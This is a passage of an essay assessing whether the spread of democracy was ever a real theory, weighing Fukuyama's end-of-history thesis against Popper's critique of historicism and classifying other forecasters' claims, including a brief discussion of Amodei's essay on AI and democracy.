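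A better test may come when Xi leaves office. Treisman argues that development makes a country ready for democracy, but that the change usually comes only after a trigger, such as the loss of a leader. When Xi took over the Party in 2012, China had only just reached Rowen's threshold, and nobody outside the Party had any say in the choice. Xi is now seventy-three and has no obvious successor. China will be about twice as rich when he is replaced as it was in 2012. If the Party again chooses the leader in private, it will be much harder to accept that democracy in China is only delayed.

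## Whether inevitable progress was ever a theory

Since 1989 people have called the spread of democracy inevitable far more often than they have explained why it should be. Anyone who makes the claim has to identify a cause that moves countries towards liberal democracy, or they have only described the past. They also need a reason to think this cause wins when something else, such as a rich government's police, works against it. Otherwise they have shown only that democracy could spread everywhere, not that it must. Finally, they have to name a result that would show they were wrong, because a claim that fits every outcome isn't a prediction.

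### Laws and trends

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that no theory of history could justify such a claim. He argued this in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as journal articles in 1944 and 1945 and as a book in 1957. By historicism he meant the belief that history moves by necessity, according to its own principles, towards a fixed end. Marx was one of his main targets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accused historicists of confusing laws with trends.

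A scientific law covers every case of a certain kind, past or future, while a trend is something that happened in a particular place over a particular period. The number of democracies rose between 1975 and 1990, but this implies nothing about 1991, because a trend can stop or reverse when the conditions it depends on change.

Most scientific predictions are conditional. Popper gave the example of a thread that can hold only one pound. It will break under two, but nobody can say when without knowing what someone will hang on it. Astronomers can still predict the day of an eclipse, because the solar system is isolated, hardly changes and repeats the same motions. Popper concluded that successful eclipse forecasts give us no "valid reason for expecting that we can predict revolutions".

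Unlike planets, countries copy their neighbours, and the rates at which they gained and lost democracy changed a great deal after 2005. Fukuyama also described History as a single process that includes all peoples, so it happens only once. Popper remarked that someone who watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, could not foresee the butterfly; we can foresee it because we have seen other caterpillars change.

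A defender of Fukuyama can reply that there is only one History but nearly two hundred countries, and that political scientists can compare them. Most of the useful evidence about democracy comes from such comparisons. They support claims about what tends to happen to a country in certain circumstances, but they can't show that those circumstances will keep arising until every country is a democracy.

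Popper came to think that his original articles had only shown historicism to be a poor method, so he added what he considered an actual refutation. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history, and that nobody can scientifically predict future discoveries, because predicting a discovery would mean having already made it. So nobody can predict the parts of history that depend on those discoveries. People can still predict plenty else. For example, a government can estimate fairly well how many seventy-year-olds the country will have in twenty years without knowing what physicists will find in the meantime.

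Popper's argument bears on Fukuyama more than on most theorists, because science drives his Mechanism. Fukuyama could answer that he only had to predict that scientists would keep adding to knowledge, not what they would add. That answer would have been enough in 1992, when he treated all of science as pushing history in the same direction. But he in effect conceded Popper's point when he later decided that biotechnology might start a post-human history, and that the political effect of an invention depends on what the invention is.

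### Direction without necessity

In a passage quoted by Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, Popper wrote that explained trends exist but persist only as long as "certain specific initial conditions" do. He criticized John Stuart Mill and other historicists for treating trends as unconditional. Most of his criticism therefore does not apply to someone who calls the spread of democracy a trend and says what it depends on.

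Some of Marx's defenders worked out how a theory could give history a direction without positing a law of progress. *Analytical Marxism and the debate on social evolution* (2002) reports that the sociologist Erik Olin Wright and the philosophers Andrew Levine and Elliott Sober consider a theory historical only if it has "the idea of direction" built into it.

History can move in one direction even if each step depends on chance. Suppose that in any century there is a one in ten chance that people greatly improve how they produce things, and that they seldom lose an improvement once they have it. The chance of no improvement in a thousand years is 35 percent (0.9 to the power of 10), and in four thousand years it is 1.5 percent. People will almost certainly produce more after four thousand years than at the start, even though no particular century had to bring an improvement.

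A theory of progress that assumes people seldom lose what they have gained fits technology much better than democracy, because countries lose elected governments far more often than they lose inventions. Such a theory can therefore give us a reason to expect more democracies than there were in 1900, but not to expect every country to be a democracy.

Marxists also needed a way to deal with exceptions. The philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed out that if a meteor wiped out humanity, this would not refute a theory of how societies develop in normal conditions. Biologists likewise don't revise their theory of how oaks grow when a squirrel eats an acorn.

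The allowance is reasonable as long as the theorist says in advance what he counts as normal. Fukuyama sometimes decided afterwards. In 1989 he wrote that Hitler represented "a diseased bypath in the general course of European development". But Hitler emerged from within that development. He came to power in one of the most industrialised and best-educated countries in the world, and millions of Germans voted for him. If a theorist can set Nazi Germany aside as a disease, he can do the same with any country that doesn't fit his theory.

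If one collects the qualifications scattered through Fukuyama's work, his theory fits the conditional form that Popper allowed. On this reading, a country will probably become a liberal democracy, and probably stay one, if it has a competent state, its economy grows through industry and not just oil, and its citizens want others to recognise them as equals more than they want to belong to a superior nation.

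Researchers could refute this by finding that such countries were no more likely than others to become or remain democratic. But the condition about equality nearly assumes the answer, because people who want equal standing are already close to wanting equal votes.

Even in this form, the theory doesn't predict how many countries will ever satisfy the conditions. In the 2006 afterword, Fukuyama admitted that he had no theory of how competent states arise. He also recalled Huntington's earlier argument that political decay was "just as likely as development", and added that there had been a great deal of decay in the past generation. If competent states can decay as easily as they develop, the theory doesn't imply that most countries will end up as democracies.

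### What Fukuyama wrote about inevitability

In 1989 Fukuyama made a point of rejecting one kind of inevitability, "the materialist determinism that says that liberal economics inevitably produces liberal politics". He associated this sort of thinking with what he called the *Wall Street Journal* school, which treated people as rational seekers of profit. As a counterexample, he cited Max Weber's account of employers who raised the piece rate and expected peasants to produce more. A peasant used to earning two and a half marks a day could now earn that with less work, so he worked less.

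The peasant's values determined how he responded to money, and Fukuyama thought that ideas determined larger matters too. The defects of socialist economies had been obvious for thirty or forty years, yet China and the Soviet Union moved away from central planning only in the 1980s. He wrote that material conditions had in no way made this change inevitable, and that it happened because their leaders had given up one idea for another.

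Fukuyama rejected the view that economics makes progress inevitable, but his account of ideas made it inevitable again. If ideas reshape the world to match them, and the argument over ideas is finished, then liberal democracy will eventually spread. He attributed this reasoning to Kojève, for whom the liberal state "would eventually become victorious throughout the material world".

Fukuyama's own wording was not much more cautious. He wrote that political liberalism was following economic liberalism in Asia "with seeming inevitability", and he called the spread of Western consumer culture "ineluctable". In his last paragraph he wrote of the civilisation that Europeans had built since 1945, "I recognize its inevitability", but in the next sentence he suggested that centuries of boredom might get history started again. The two sentences are compatible only if liberal society was bound to arrive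 but might not last.

In *Reflections on the end of history, five years later* (1995), published in *History and Theory*, Fukuyama told critics that they had mistaken the kind of claim he was making, and he separated two questions. Whether we have reached the end of history is a normative question about whether liberal democratic institutions are just and adequate, so a new dictatorship somewhere can't settle it. Whether History has a direction is an empirical question, and he still answered yes. He thought economic modernisation gave people "a basis for believing" that democratic capitalist institutions would gradually spread, but added that this conclusion "does no more than give us hope" that world history is progressive.

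Fukuyama still expected the institutions to spread, and his remark about hope concerned only whether their spread was progress. The number of democracies cannot show that democracy is just, because a process can move steadily in one direction without that direction being good. Fukuyama was rather gloomy about whether democracy could be shown to be just, writing that Nietzsche and Heidegger had put its philosophical grounds in jeopardy.

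The distinction between a prediction and a judgement about justice is sound, but it does not fit all of Fukuyama's earlier work. The 1992 book mainly asks whether History leads most of humanity to liberal democracy, which is a question about what will happen. If the end of history is instead a judgement about justice, his chapters on Spain, South Korea and the Soviet economy support it only indirectly, by showing which systems work.

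Fukuyama sounded surprisingly confident after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In an essay of June 2002, reprinted in *Francis Fukuyama and History's End*, he wrote that his hypothesis remained correct. He thought Western institutions "hold all the cards" against radical Islamism and would therefore keep spreading in the long run. He also wrote that economic development leads to democracy "not inevitably", but often enough for their correlation to be one of the few accepted "laws" of political science. Popper would have called this correlation a trend rather than a law.

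The essay ends by warning that there is "no inevitability to historical progress" and that few good outcomes come without leadership and courage. Fukuyama's reason was the fate of German fascism, which he wrote had ended because the Allies bombed Germany to rubble and occupied it, not because of its own moral contradictions. If he was right, the twentieth-century trend towards democracy depended on the Allies winning the war.

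In 2006 Fukuyama wrote that his view was not "a rigid form of historical determinism like Marxism", but that underlying forces gave reason to expect more democracy at the end of human social evolution than at its beginning. This is by far the weakest version of his thesis, and hardly anyone would dispute it. Even if more than half of today's democracies failed, there would still be more than in 1900.

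In his November 2026 conversation with Dalmia, Fukuyama still defended the idea that history has a direction. He told her that people send him comments several times a week about how he thought history had ended, usually because of something in the news. He wrote his memoir partly to try once more to clear this up.

In that interview he warned that pessimism about democracy can be self-fulfilling, which is hard to reconcile with any law of history. Popper called this the "Oedipus effect", after the prophecy that led Oedipus to kill his father. Unlike an astronomer's forecast, a political forecast can affect what it predicts, since voters who hear that democracy is doomed may stay at home. If people's expectations help determine the outcome, nobody can forecast it unconditionally.

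Fukuyama also accepted Dalmia's summary of his later work, including her statement that the human tendency to turn the state over to friends and family "never goes away". His theory therefore includes a permanent cause working against liberal democracy as well as causes that favour it. He has good reasons to think citizens can resist this tendency, but he has not explained why they must always succeed.

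### Clarification or retreat

The case that Fukuyama only clarified his position is that he had already made most of his qualifications in the 1989 essay, where he also declined to make predictions for policy purposes, and in the last pages of the 1992 book. An essay in Law & Liberty takes this view, arguing that he defends universal history cautiously and that his argument is "nimbler than often reported".

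Readers of the 1992 book had grounds for thinking it made a stronger claim. Rustin, in *No Exit from Capitalism*, summarised it as holding that "we may confidently expect" democracy's further spread. McCarney, in *Shaping Ends*, collected some of the passages that gave this impression. In one, Fukuyama described a process that "dictates a common evolutionary pattern for all human societies". In another, he called capitalism "in some sense inevitable for advanced countries".

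McCarney compared these with the last chapter, where dissatisfied people can always restart history, and called Fukuyama's approach "double-minded". He also argued that the book's real message was that liberal democracy is a passing form, already well on the way to dissolution. This goes too far, because Fukuyama thought that bored citizens might one day reject liberal democracy, not that they had begun to. But McCarney was right that the book contains two incompatible positions.

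In *Francis Fukuyama Between Meme and Man*, Moyn (2026) argues that Fukuyama misled too many people about the meaning of the last forty years, "not just because he was reduced to a meme". The charge is partly fair, since Fukuyama chose to write "guarantees" and "inevitability", but it is less fair to blame him for readers who didn't read far enough to reach his qualifications.

Fukuyama's conclusion has changed less than his reasons for it. In 1989 he thought that culture and ideas shaped economic life, as they had for Weber's peasants. In 2002 he wrote that science changes the economy, that economic change then tends to bring democracy, and that culture converges last and least. This nearly reverses his earlier order and is close to the materialism he had warned against.

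The reversal was only partial. In a note to the 1989 text, Fukuyama attributed Soviet reform partly to Moscow's fear of falling behind in military technology, and in the 1992 book he gave science a large role but denied that it made democracy necessary. Still, the later versions hardly use what had been his only real argument for expecting the liberal ideal to win everywhere, the claim that ideas remake the world in their own image.

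Fukuyama retreated from the Hegelian reasoning that might have made the spread of democracy inevitable, though he had never defended it in depth. His newer argument, that economic development makes democracy more likely, supports only a tendency toward democracy, not its universal victory. He had little to retreat from on timing, exceptions and the continuing possibility of violence, and his later statements on these mostly repeat what he wrote at the start.

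### Other believers

Others who expected democracy to spread differed in the kind of claim they made at least as much as in their confidence.

| Kind of claim | Who made it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Kojève on the universal homogeneous state; Zoellick on China (2005) | Hard to say, because neither gave a date |
| Tendency | Lipset; Treisman; Fukuyama in most of his work | Rich countries being no more likely than poor ones to become or stay democratic |
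| Dated forecast | Modelski and Perry; Rowen | The date passing without the result |
| Conditional policy bet | Lake on enlargement (1993); Clinton on trade with China (2000) | The policy going ahead without the political change |
| Rhetoric or hope | Clinton's "inevitable" (1997); Bush's second inaugural address (2005) | Nothing that either man named |

These categories suit individual statements better than the people who made them. Clinton appears twice, and even his March 2000 speech could go in more than one row. Modelski and Perry gave a date, but their curve assumes a law. Zoellick's sentence is worded as a law, but he was a diplomat urging China to change and may have meant it as encouragement.

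Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), a well-known later use of Fukuyama's name, belongs with the policy bets. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, discussed what powerful AI might do for peace and democracy. He noted that the final triumph Fukuyama had written about "hasn't happened yet", and saw no strong reason to believe that AI would inherently favour democracy. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a lead in the technology, use it to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that support them. He wrote that this "could optimistically lead to an 'eternal 1991'", in which democracies keep the upper hand and "Fukuyama's dreams are realized". But he called the triumph of liberal democracy "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely", and thought that people would have to fight for it. The word "dreams" does not fit Fukuyama's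 thesis well, since he had expected the end of history to be "a very sad event".

A policy can be worth trying even when it is unlikely to succeed. An official who thought trade had a one-in-ten chance of loosening the Communist Party's hold on China could reasonably have supported it if he also expected it to do little harm and sell a lot of cars. But he would have needed a plan in case the Party kept its hold. Someone who believes that reform is inevitable has no reason to make such a plan. The 2000 trade law also ended the yearly review in which Congress might have noticed that the policy was going badly.
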